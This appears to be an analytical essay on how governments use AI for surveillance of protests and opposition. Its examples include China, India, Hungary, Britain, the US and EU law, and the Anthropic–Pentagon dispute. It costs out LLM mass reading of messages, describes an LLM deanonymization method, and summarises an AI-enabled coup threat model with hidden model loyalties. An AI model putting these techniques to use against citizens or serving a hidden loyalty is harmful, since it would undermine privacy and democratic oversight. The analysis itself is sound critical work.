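*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 international sales of surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. It shares four authors with *AI-tocracy*, the study of unrest and police software in China. The researchers started from a bibliography by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, then searched company websites and news reports, and research assistants checked each deal. China was the largest exporter, with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215.

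| Importing countries, among the 100 largest economies | Average deals from all exporters | From China | From the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 mature democracies | 18.2 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 52 autocracies and weak democracies | 8.5 | 2.2 | 0.8 |

Mature democracies bought more surveillance AI overall, probably because they are richer, but China's sales leaned towards autocracies and weak democracies, a group that includes many elected governments. Beraja and colleagues compared surveillance AI with other advanced products, such as robots and drones, to check whether everything China sells followed this pattern. China's sales of surveillance AI leaned towards these countries by about 22 percentage points more than its sales of the other products. American exports showed no such difference.

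Autocracies and weak democracies were 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to buy surveillance AI from China in a year when unrest was one standard deviation higher. There was no such increase in mature democracies, or in purchases of American surveillance AI. Chinese police bought more facial recognition in the quarter after unrest, but the export data are yearly, so they don't show whether foreign governments bought the software before or after the protests.

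These purchases may help a regime survive, but the evidence for this is thin. Of the 21 autocracies and weak democracies that bought an above-median amount of Chinese surveillance AI in years of high unrest, one later became a consolidated democracy. Of the other 23, five did. A gap this large would arise by chance about one time in five. The quality of elections also declined more in countries that bought more, but Beraja and colleagues do not claim that the software caused this. A government tightening control may buy cameras and harass the opposition at the same time.

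The data come mostly from company announcements, so secret sales are missing. They also include sales to private buyers and some harmless projects, such as security equipment for a bridge. American companies may be less willing to announce sales to dictators, though leaving out the United States barely changed the main results.

### American equipment in China's police databases

China imported a great deal of surveillance technology before it exported any. In an Associated Press investigation, *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick*, Kang (2025) concluded that American companies had largely designed and built the country's system. The evidence includes classified Chinese blueprints, leaked emails from a surveillance company, thousands of purchase records and more than 100 interviews.

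The case is strongest for the databases. In 2009 IBM worked with Huadi, a Chinese state-owned defence contractor, on the second phase of the Golden Shield, the police project that alerts officials when a petitioner books a train. That July, deadly riots broke out in Xinjiang. Three engineers who worked for the regional government said officials thought the police had failed to foresee the riots because they could not identify suspects. Police there already used American equipment, but their databases were not connected. In an August pamphlet, IBM cited the riots and offered to help officials "prevent problems before they happen".

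Companies often say that they cannot control what customers do with general-purpose products such as hard drives and databases. This defence is reasonable, but less so when the seller advertises the product for political control. Sales material from IBM, Dell, Cisco and Seagate used official Chinese phrases such as "stability maintenance" and "key persons". In 2019 Dell and a Chinese partner promoted a laptop with "all-race recognition".

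IBM called its dealings with Chinese agencies "old, stale interactions" and said it had banned sales to police in Xinjiang and Tibet since 2015. It also said it had no record of anyone selling its i2 police analysis software to the Xinjiang police. Other companies that responded said they had followed the law. They may be right, because the United States banned exports of police equipment to China after the 1989 Tiananmen massacre, but the ban does not cover many newer or general-purpose products. A later Associated Press investigation found that five successive American administrations had allowed, and sometimes helped, such sales.

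The investigation is weaker evidence of what China depends on now, because American sales slowed considerably from 2019 and Chinese companies have since replaced some of the equipment. Police still use Nvidia and Intel chips and pay to maintain older American systems.

### Delhi's protest cameras

India is a useful test of how an elected government uses these tools because its courts have made the police give their own account. In May 2026 the authorities cancelled the results of the national medical entrance exam, in which about 2.2 million students had competed for some 130,000 places, after a paper leaked. From June, tens of thousands of the students gathered at Jantar Mantar, Delhi's traditional protest site, to demand the education minister's resignation. The Cockroach Janta Party led the protests. It began as an online joke after India's chief justice compared jobless young people to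 cockroaches, and its name mocks the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party's.

*In Modi's India, somebody is always watching* (Inzamam and Kar, 2026) describes what the two journalists saw while covering the protests. Cameras from Delhi's "Safe City" programme, some with AI software, lined the streets around the protest site. A permanent tower recorded the site around the clock, and drones flew overhead. A police van called Ikshana used eight cameras to compare the faces of people passing by with police databases. Police also used tear gas, pellet guns and batons against the crowds.

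William Tharien, a 19-year-old student who often attended rallies, said he had seen police detaining students at a metro station. He said officers recognised people from footage by their bags or the style of their masks. If the police were stopping people on their way to a rally, this was preventive repression, as in Moscow's metro. But this is one student's account, and officers may have recognised the bags by studying the video themselves, without face matching.

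The Delhi police say they used facial recognition only to find people with criminal records. They told the Supreme Court in August that the system had identified 2,873 such people at the protest site between 20 and 26 July, according to Roy's *Facial recognition tech used at CJP protests*.

This account leaves out most of the people affected, because the software has to measure every face in view and compare it with the database to find out who has a record. It also makes mistakes, and the total number of matches doesn't show how many. If, for illustration, it scanned 100,000 faces that week and wrongly matched 1% of them, about 1,000 of the 2,873 matches would be false.

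Police files can also include people who have committed no crime. A 2022 law lets police collect fingerprints, photographs and other data, and keep them for 75 years. Two students are challenging the law because police photographed and fingerprinted them after what they describe as a peaceful campus protest in April 2025, according to Particle.news' *Delhi High Court Seeks Centre's Response to Plea Challenging Biometric Data Law*. One of the students was not charged. If the matching software uses such files, police could use photographs taken after one protest to identify a student at the next.

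### What the courts asked the Delhi police

Aishe Ghosh, a former student union president, asked the Delhi High Court in July to examine the surveillance at Jantar Mantar. The government's lawyer, Solicitor General Tushar Mehta, replied that police film every major protest so they can identify those responsible if something goes wrong. He added that protesters film themselves, and that nobody can reasonably expect privacy at a public demonstration, according to Prokerala's *Centre tells Delhi HC every protest is videographed as accepted law-and-order measure* (2026).

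Ghosh's lawyer cited *Puttaswamy*, the Supreme Court judgment that made privacy a fundamental right in India, to argue that it protects people in public places too. This is the stronger argument about facial recognition, because an ordinary video shows that somebody was there, while a match to a national database adds their name and can be repeated at every other camera.

The judges asked whether the police had ever written the guidelines that the Supreme Court called for in a 2018 case about protests, according to Bar and Bench's *Ensuring law and order, not snooping*. *Jantar Mantar Protests* (Prasad, 2026) reports that on 28 July the judges suggested that Ghosh study the police's procedures and the data protection law, then file a new petition.

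By then A. A. Rahim, an opposition member of parliament, had petitioned the Supreme Court to stop biometric surveillance of peaceful gatherings until parliament passes a law on it. India has no dedicated law on facial recognition, as Kava and Karunakaran explain in an article on the Delhi police. Under *Puttaswamy*, the state may intrude on privacy only if a law authorises it, the aim is legitimate and the intrusion is proportionate. The government can argue that its aim is legitimate, since crowds sometimes turn violent, but it has much more trouble showing that a law authorises the surveillance.

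Rahim also argues that the police have changed the software's purpose. The Pioneer's *Plea in SC against Delhi Police's facial recognition usage* (2026) reports his claim that they previously said it was for tracing missing people and identifying the dead. The police confirmed in answer to a freedom of information request that they had not assessed its effect on privacy before using it.

### Hungary's banned marches

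In March 2025, Hungary's parliament let police ban gatherings that break the country's restrictions on showing homosexuality to minors. It made attending a banned gathering an offence, with fines of up to 200,000 forints (about €500), and allowed police to use facial recognition to identify attendees. Viktor Orbán's government said the law protected children, but its obvious target was the annual Budapest Pride march.

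Police banned the march, but Budapest's mayor, Gergely Karácsony, declared it a city event and it went ahead on 28 June. Organisers estimated that well over 100,000 people came, far more than usual. In July the police said they would not fine participants. As with Iran's hijab cameras, too many people defied the rule for the threat to work. The authorities could still pursue organisers, and in January 2026 prosecutors charged Karácsony over the march.

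Orbán lost power in the April 2026 election, but later governments could still use the law and the police's facial recognition system unless parliament changed the rules.

### Britain and the United States

British police say they use live facial recognition to find wanted people, including at protests. In 2018 South Wales Police used it outside an arms fair in Cardiff where the campaigner Ed Bridges was demonstrating. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the force had acted unlawfully, partly because its rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to put the cameras. The court did not ban the technology, and police forces have since expanded its use under revised policies.

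After anti-immigrant riots in August 2024, Britain's prime minister, Keir Starmer, promised wider use of facial recognition and court orders to stop violent offenders travelling to the next riot. This is also prevention, but the stated target was people involved in violence. In 2025, after protests outside hotels housing asylum seekers, the government announced a national police team to watch social media for signs of unrest, which ministers said would help local forces keep the public safe. Such a team has to read lawful posts to find threatening ones, so its effect on free speech depends on what it records and passes on.

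American police have combined social media monitoring with facial recognition. During the 2015 protests over the death of Freddie Gray in Baltimore, police used a service called Geofeedia to collect social media posts from the area. According to the company's marketing material, which the American Civil Liberties Union published in 2016, officers ran photographs from those posts through facial recognition to find people with outstanding warrants and arrested them directly from the crowd.

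The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2021 that six federal agencies had used facial recognition on images from the unrest and protests after George Floyd's murder in 2020. The agencies said they were looking for people suspected of crimes. The United States has no general federal law on police facial recognition, so the limits vary by state and city.

The federal government has also monitored the political views of foreign students. In March 2025 Axios reported that the State Department was using AI to search student visa holders' social media accounts for apparent support for Hamas, so it could cancel their visas. Officials said this protected national security, while critics said it punished people for joining pro-Palestinian protests. In September a federal judge ruled that the wider policy of arresting and deporting foreign students and academics for pro-Palestinian speech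 violated the First Amendment.

### European limits and their exceptions

The leading European judgment on facial recognition is *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023). In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police found photographs of this on Telegram and arrested him in the metro a week later. A Russian court fined him for failing to give notice of his one-man demonstration. Russia did not openly admit using facial recognition, but the European Court of Human Rights concluded that it had, because the court found no other convincing explanation for how police identified and found him so quickly.

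The court held that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression. It found that using such intrusive technology against a peaceful protester over a minor offence could not be necessary in a democratic society, and warned of a chilling effect. But it did not ban facial recognition. It accepted that police may use modern technology against crime, subject to detailed rules and strong safeguards. The Council of Europe, which runs the court, had expelled Russia in 2022, so the ruling has more influence on the remaining members, including Britain and Hungary, than on Russia.

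The European Union's AI Act is more specific. Since February 2025 it has banned police from using live biometric identification, such as matching the faces of people walking past a camera, in public places, except to:

- search for particular victims of crimes such as kidnapping or trafficking, or for missing people
- prevent a specific and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack
- find suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a sentence of at least four years

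A country that wants to use these exceptions must pass its own law, and a court or independent authority must normally approve each use in advance. In an emergency, police can start first and request approval within 24 hours. The exceptions don't cover attending a banned march, so police could not lawfully use live face matching to find marchers. But they could get permission to look for a terrorism suspect in the same crowd, and the cameras would then scan everybody's face.

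The ban also does not cover matching done after the event, which is how Hungarian police could identify people from photographs. The Act treats this as a high-risk use, generally requires approval within 48 hours, and prohibits untargeted searches with no link to a crime. A government can weaken that prohibition by making attendance an offence, as Hungary did. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in May the EU's negotiators agreed to postpone them until December 2027. The Act also exempts national security, which governments might interpret broadly.

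### Where the line is contested

Xinjiang's government told the Associated Press that Western countries use the same technology, and called the United States "a true surveillance state". The equipment is often similar, but a Uyghur flagged by a computer in 2017 could not challenge the police in an independent court or read criticism of them in a local newspaper. In Delhi, the police had to answer petitions and journalists worked inside the protest, and in Hungary, voters could remove the government that passed the law.

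These protections can be weak even where elections are competitive. A watchlist approved by a judge and limited to named suspects in serious crimes is much easier to defend than one that officers compile themselves from records that may include past protesters. In Serbia, Georgia and Turkey, which also hold elections, government critics have had reason to fear police cameras.

Campaigners argue that elected governments also use technology in authoritarian ways. *The 'Authoritarian Use of Technology'* (2026), by the British campaign group Privacy International, lists the United Kingdom among its examples of the authoritarian use of facial recognition. British police would reply that they are looking for wanted people, under rules that a court can review.

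Court review also has a practical weakness, because it usually comes after the protest. Bridges waited over two years for the ruling that South Wales Police had acted unlawfully, and Glukhin waited nearly four for his. The Delhi police gave the Supreme Court their account in August, weeks after scanning the crowd. A student deciding in June whether to go to Jantar Mantar had to judge the risk without knowing what the judges would say.

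## What advanced AI adds to the risk for democratic institutions

Courts and voters have checked some uses of surveillance, as in Britain and Hungary. The worry is that a fairly elected government could use advanced AI against the people who might otherwise check it or vote it out. Parts of that argument are well supported, but others are still forecasts.

### The price of reading everything

Governments that collected people's messages could never read more than a small part of them, because reading took staff. Suppose that ten million people each send 50 messages a day, or 500 million in total. At the pace of a hurried Chinese censor, 10,000 items a day, reading them all would take 50,000 people. A country of ten million with the Stasi's ratio of full-time staff to population would have a secret police of about 57,000. If each message has about 30 tokens, the word pieces that language models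 process and that companies charge for, the messages add up to 15 billion tokens a day.

In 2025 Google charged $0.10 per million tokens of input to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of its cheapest models. At that price, reading every message would cost $1,500 a day. Writing a five-token verdict on each message would add $1,000 at the output price of $0.40 per million tokens. Including 500 tokens of instructions with every hundred messages would add $250. The total is about $1 million a year, or ten cents per person.

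A cheap model will misjudge many messages, so a government would probably want a better one to check the messages it flags. If the first model flags 1% of messages, and a model 20 times as expensive reads each one with 1,000 tokens of the surrounding conversation, the second reading costs $10,000 a day. Both readings together cost less than $5 million a year.

These figures leave out the cost of collection, storage and the officers who act on the results. A government running a free model on its own computers would need enough chips, which Geedge lacked in 2024. But even if the estimate is ten times too low, many national police forces could afford it.

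The low cost of reading text with AI also makes old records more useful. Six months of messages from ten million people, the storage period set by Russia's 2016 law, come to about 2.7 trillion tokens, which the cheap model could read for $270,000. A new government could therefore search the archive for purposes nobody had in mind when the companies stored it, such as finding people who had supported a party it has just banned.

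A search for future protest organisers would still produce many false positives because so few people become organisers. Using AI to read large amounts of text works much better for answering questions about what people have already written.

### Putting names to anonymous accounts

People who criticise a government often do so under a false name. Identifying them used to take a platform's cooperation or hours of an investigator's time, so most anonymous accounts were fairly safe.

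Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether language models could identify people from their online posts. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave an AI agent with web search a summary of what each person had written. The agent named 226 people (67%) correctly and 25 wrongly, and made no guess about the rest, so 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

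Their second method works on many accounts at once. A model summarises what each account reveals, and a search picks out the 100 accounts most similar to a known person. Another model chooses one of these or none, and a stronger model checks the choice and rates its confidence. The researchers tested the method on 987 LinkedIn profiles and a pool of about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. When they set the confidence threshold so that 99% of accepted matches were correct, it matched 45.1% of the profiles. An older method, which compares lists of attributes such as employer and city, matched 0.1%.

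Matching accounts gets harder as the pool grows, but only gradually. With 90% of accepted matches correct, the share of correct matches found fell from 68% in a pool of 1,000 to 55% in the full pool. The researchers project about 45% for a million accounts.

These results overstate how easily police could unmask a careful dissident, because people who link their forum account to their CV are not trying to hide, and every person in these tests had a match in the pool. The method also works much better on people who write more. In a test on film fans on Reddit, at 90% precision, it matched 3% of people who had mentioned one film in both sets of posts and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. The team also tried the agent on interviews with 33 scientists, which the AI company Anthropic had published with some details removed. By the team's own judgement, the agent identified nine correctly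 and two wrongly. This rate is lower, but the scientists had been promised some privacy.

China has less need for AI agents that identify anonymous users on its own platforms, because it already ties accounts to registered phone numbers. The agents would be more useful against exiles or people who post on foreign sites through a VPN. Elected governments may gain more, because police generally need some legal process to get a user's name from a platform but don't need anyone's permission to run an agent on public posts. A wrong match could also put an innocent person under investigation, with no platform records to show the mistake.

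### Fewer people who can refuse

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. In *Digital Authoritarianism and Nonviolent Action*, a report for the United States Institute of Peace, Cebul and Pinckney (2021) argue that AI weakens this restraint in two ways. It helps a regime stop protests early, so there are fewer scenes of violence that might turn police officers and soldiers against it. It also moves work from large numbers of police and informers to a few engineers and managers, whose loyalty the regime can watch more closely.

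Past refusals by security forces show what a ruler would gain from AI that could replace them. Tunisia's generals refused to crush the uprising of 2010–11, and President Ben Ali fled. In Ukraine in 2004, opposition figures used family ties to reach informal agreements with soldiers not to attack protesters. Refusal is not always enough, however. In Belarus in 2020, police officers publicly took off their uniforms, but Alexander Lukashenko stayed in power.

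The more people work on an illegal programme, the harder it is to keep secret. If each person has a 1% chance of exposing it in a given year, a staff of 1,000 will almost certainly produce a leak that year, while a staff of 20 has about an 18% chance of producing one. In 2015 Zoran Zaev, then opposition leader in what is now North Macedonia, published recordings of tapped phone calls. He accused the government of bugging about 20,000 people, including judges and journalists, and said insiders in the security service had given him the material. The prime minister, Nikola Gruevski, blamed foreign spies, but resigned the following January under a deal brokered by the European Union. If software did the listening, there would be fewer insiders who could leak such recordings.

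Relying on so few people also carries risks for the ruler, because each of the 20 people has access to far more and is harder to replace. A single programmer took technical documents about SORM, Russia's surveillance system, out of the country.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that if AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a small group could seize power without winning those people over. A head of state might deploy systems loyal to one person, or developers might build in a hidden loyalty. A few people might also keep the most capable systems to themselves. Davidson et al. recommend that developers train models to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders audit them for hidden loyalties, and share access to powerful systems among several institutions.

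No coup of this kind has happened, and the evidence for the cooperation argument is mixed. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police forces hired fewer people after buying facial recognition. But China still relies on grid workers to knock on doors, and in January 2026 Iran needed large numbers of armed men to fire on crowds. AI has replaced some of the people who watch the population but far fewer of those who arrest and shoot, and governments have fallen when people in this second group refused orders.

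### The people a government can already name

Unknown organisers are hard to identify because they are so rare that a search for them also flags many other people. Judges and party leaders lack this protection because their names are public. A government that wants to weaken democratic institutions can start with a short list of such people and use AI to learn as much as it can about them.

**Journalists' sources.** Suppose a newspaper publishes details from a document that 300 officials could open. The government holds their work emails and the log of who opened the file. A model could compare the article's details with what each official knew, then check the phone records of the most likely suspects for contact with the reporter. Investigators have long done this by hand for serious leaks. If it cost a few dollars, a ministry could do it for every embarrassing story, and officials who expected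 that would stop talking to reporters.

An opposition party needs privacy to choose candidates, raise money and argue about strategy. In 2021 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that someone had repeatedly hacked Krzysztof Brejza's phone with Pegasus spyware in 2019, while he was running the Polish opposition's election campaign. State television broadcast doctored versions of his messages during the campaign. It is impossible to say whether this affected the result. One hacked phone yields thousands of messages, and language models would make it practical to read those of hundreds of local organisers.

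A government could look for leverage over judges in their tax returns, property records and relatives' businesses. At $2 per million tokens, having a model read a million-token file on each of 2,000 judges would cost $4,000. Most files would contain nothing serious, but a minor breach may be enough to start a disciplinary case. A judge who knows that the file exists has a reason to be careful even if nobody mentions it, which makes this kind of pressure very hard to prove.

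Campaigns rely on volunteers who persuade people to vote, and elections rely on observers and polling staff. Suppose a party has 50 volunteers in a district, each of whom would bring out 100 supporters who would otherwise stay at home. If officials find reasons to question or reassign ten of them in the final week, the party loses 1,000 votes, enough to lose a seat it would otherwise have won by 800. Everyone in the district can still vote, so an observer at the polling station would see nothing wrong.

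All four mechanisms are older than AI, and a determined government can use them without it. AI reduces the labor they require enough for governments to use them routinely, including against minor figures whom nobody previously had time to investigate.

### Access, encryption and tools for the other side

The main objection is that governments lack data more than they lack the means to analyse it. The estimate for reading everyone's messages assumes that the government has them. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and receiver can read a message unless the police break into one of their phones. Even China's police struggle to connect their own databases.

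How much AI adds to surveillance depends on the country. Chinese platforms can read their users' messages and must cooperate with the state, so the limit there was the number of people available to read them. In most democracies, the law and encryption keep much private text out of reach, so AI adds less. It adds most where the data is already open or for sale, as with public posts and location records.

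Courts still bind governments, but they act slowly and work best on cases that people know about. Someone who loses a job or a court posting because of a secret file may never learn that the file existed.

Citizens can use the same tools. Reporters can use a language model to search a large leak, and researchers could adapt the matching method of Lermen and colleagues to look for government commenters who pose as ordinary users. In Hong Kong in 2019, protesters used a phone app that showed where the police were. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* predicts that the state will have the advantage at first, because advanced surveillance needs money and central coordination, but that citizens will catch up as they learn how the systems work and get better tools.

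That seems right for evading cameras, but less so for the four groups above. A judge can have a language model as good as the interior ministry's and still have no access to the minister's phone records.

### Buying data and buying AI

In the United States, the government can get personal data without hacking or warrants by buying it. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a person's historical location records from a phone company. But apps also collect location data, and data brokers sell it. In a court brief, ACLU and CDT (2026), two American civil liberties groups, argue that no federal statute stops agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a warrant or court order to obtain. They also argue that intelligence agencies take a narrow view of how far the Constitution protects such data. The reports they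 cite include one from 2025 that the immigration enforcement agency, ICE, planned to buy a tool that tracks hundreds of millions of phones every day, and another that the Border Patrol was monitoring drivers and detaining some for "suspicious" travel patterns. The Border Patrol's approach resembles the rules that flagged people in Xinjiang, though with far milder consequences.

A bill to close this gap, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, passed the House of Representatives in April 2024, but the Senate did not vote on it before that Congress ended. Even with a ban on government purchases, agencies would keep the data they already hold, and brokers could still sell data to private contractors and political parties.

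Governments can also set conditions when they buy AI, such as testing, audits and a record of each search. American rules from April 2025 require federal agencies to test and monitor "high-impact" AI, but they exempt national security systems, which are the hardest for outsiders to see. Procurement rules also don't cover free models that an agency runs itself. And because governments write these rules, one that wants fewer limits on its use of AI can demand that in its contracts, as the US Defense Department did in 2026.

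### Anthropic and the Defense Department

AI companies publish policies that forbid customers from using their models in certain ways. The dispute between Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Defense Department tested how well such a policy holds up when the customer is a government.

The US Defense Department began using Claude in military operations in 2024, according to a court order reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. Anthropic loosened its terms for national security work, but its contracts still banned the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what followed. In January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic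 three days to accept. The company refused on 26 February, and on 3 March Hegseth formally declared its products a supply chain risk. The department then ordered staff to remove them within 180 days. President Trump also banned Anthropic's products across the government.

The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The department objected to a company deciding what the military may do. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, supported the government in court. It argues that a supplier may refuse the government's business, but should not become part of military systems while keeping a "private veto over lawful operations".

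Anthropic said that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights and that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. It said the designation was retaliation for its views on AI safety and had cost it billions of dollars in business.

Much of the disagreement is about what "lawful" covers. If mass surveillance of Americans is already illegal, the department would have given up little by accepting the clause, and the clause would have protected people very little. But if ACLU and CDT are right about data brokers, an agency could lawfully buy location data on millions of people and have a model search it for those who attended a protest. The clause would matter most in such a case, which many people would call mass surveillance.

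The government's argument about accountability is strong for decisions in war, where a company has no mandate to overrule elected leaders. It is weaker for domestic surveillance, which can be used against the people who hold those leaders to account. But Anthropic's managers are not accountable to voters, and a company free to limit how the government uses its AI could impose limits that the public would dislike. A law passed by Congress would answer both complaints. Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, criticises Congress in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) for leaving people's privacy to the choices of private companies.

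Hegseth had used two different laws against Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts, which disagreed. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, found that the government had unlawfully retaliated. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Lin saw no meaningful threat to national security in the company's products. She struck down one designation and blocked Trump's ban and an order that barred military contractors from doing business with the company. A week later the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, signalled that relations were improving, according to *Anthropic Back in Trump’s Favour, Says US Commerce Chief* (Reuters, 2026).

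On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority rejected the claim of retaliation and accepted Hegseth's argument that an over-restricted model might shut down unexpectedly and cause an operation to fail. That reasoning is about reliability in combat and has little to do with domestic surveillance.

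On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending in the second half of November. Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

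Even if Anthropic won in court, usage policies would be a limited safeguard. The clause covered only Americans, and the company can rewrite its own terms, as it has already done for national security work. It may also be unable to see what a customer does on a classified network. A court can stop the government from punishing a company that refuses its terms, but the government can still buy from a competitor that accepts them.
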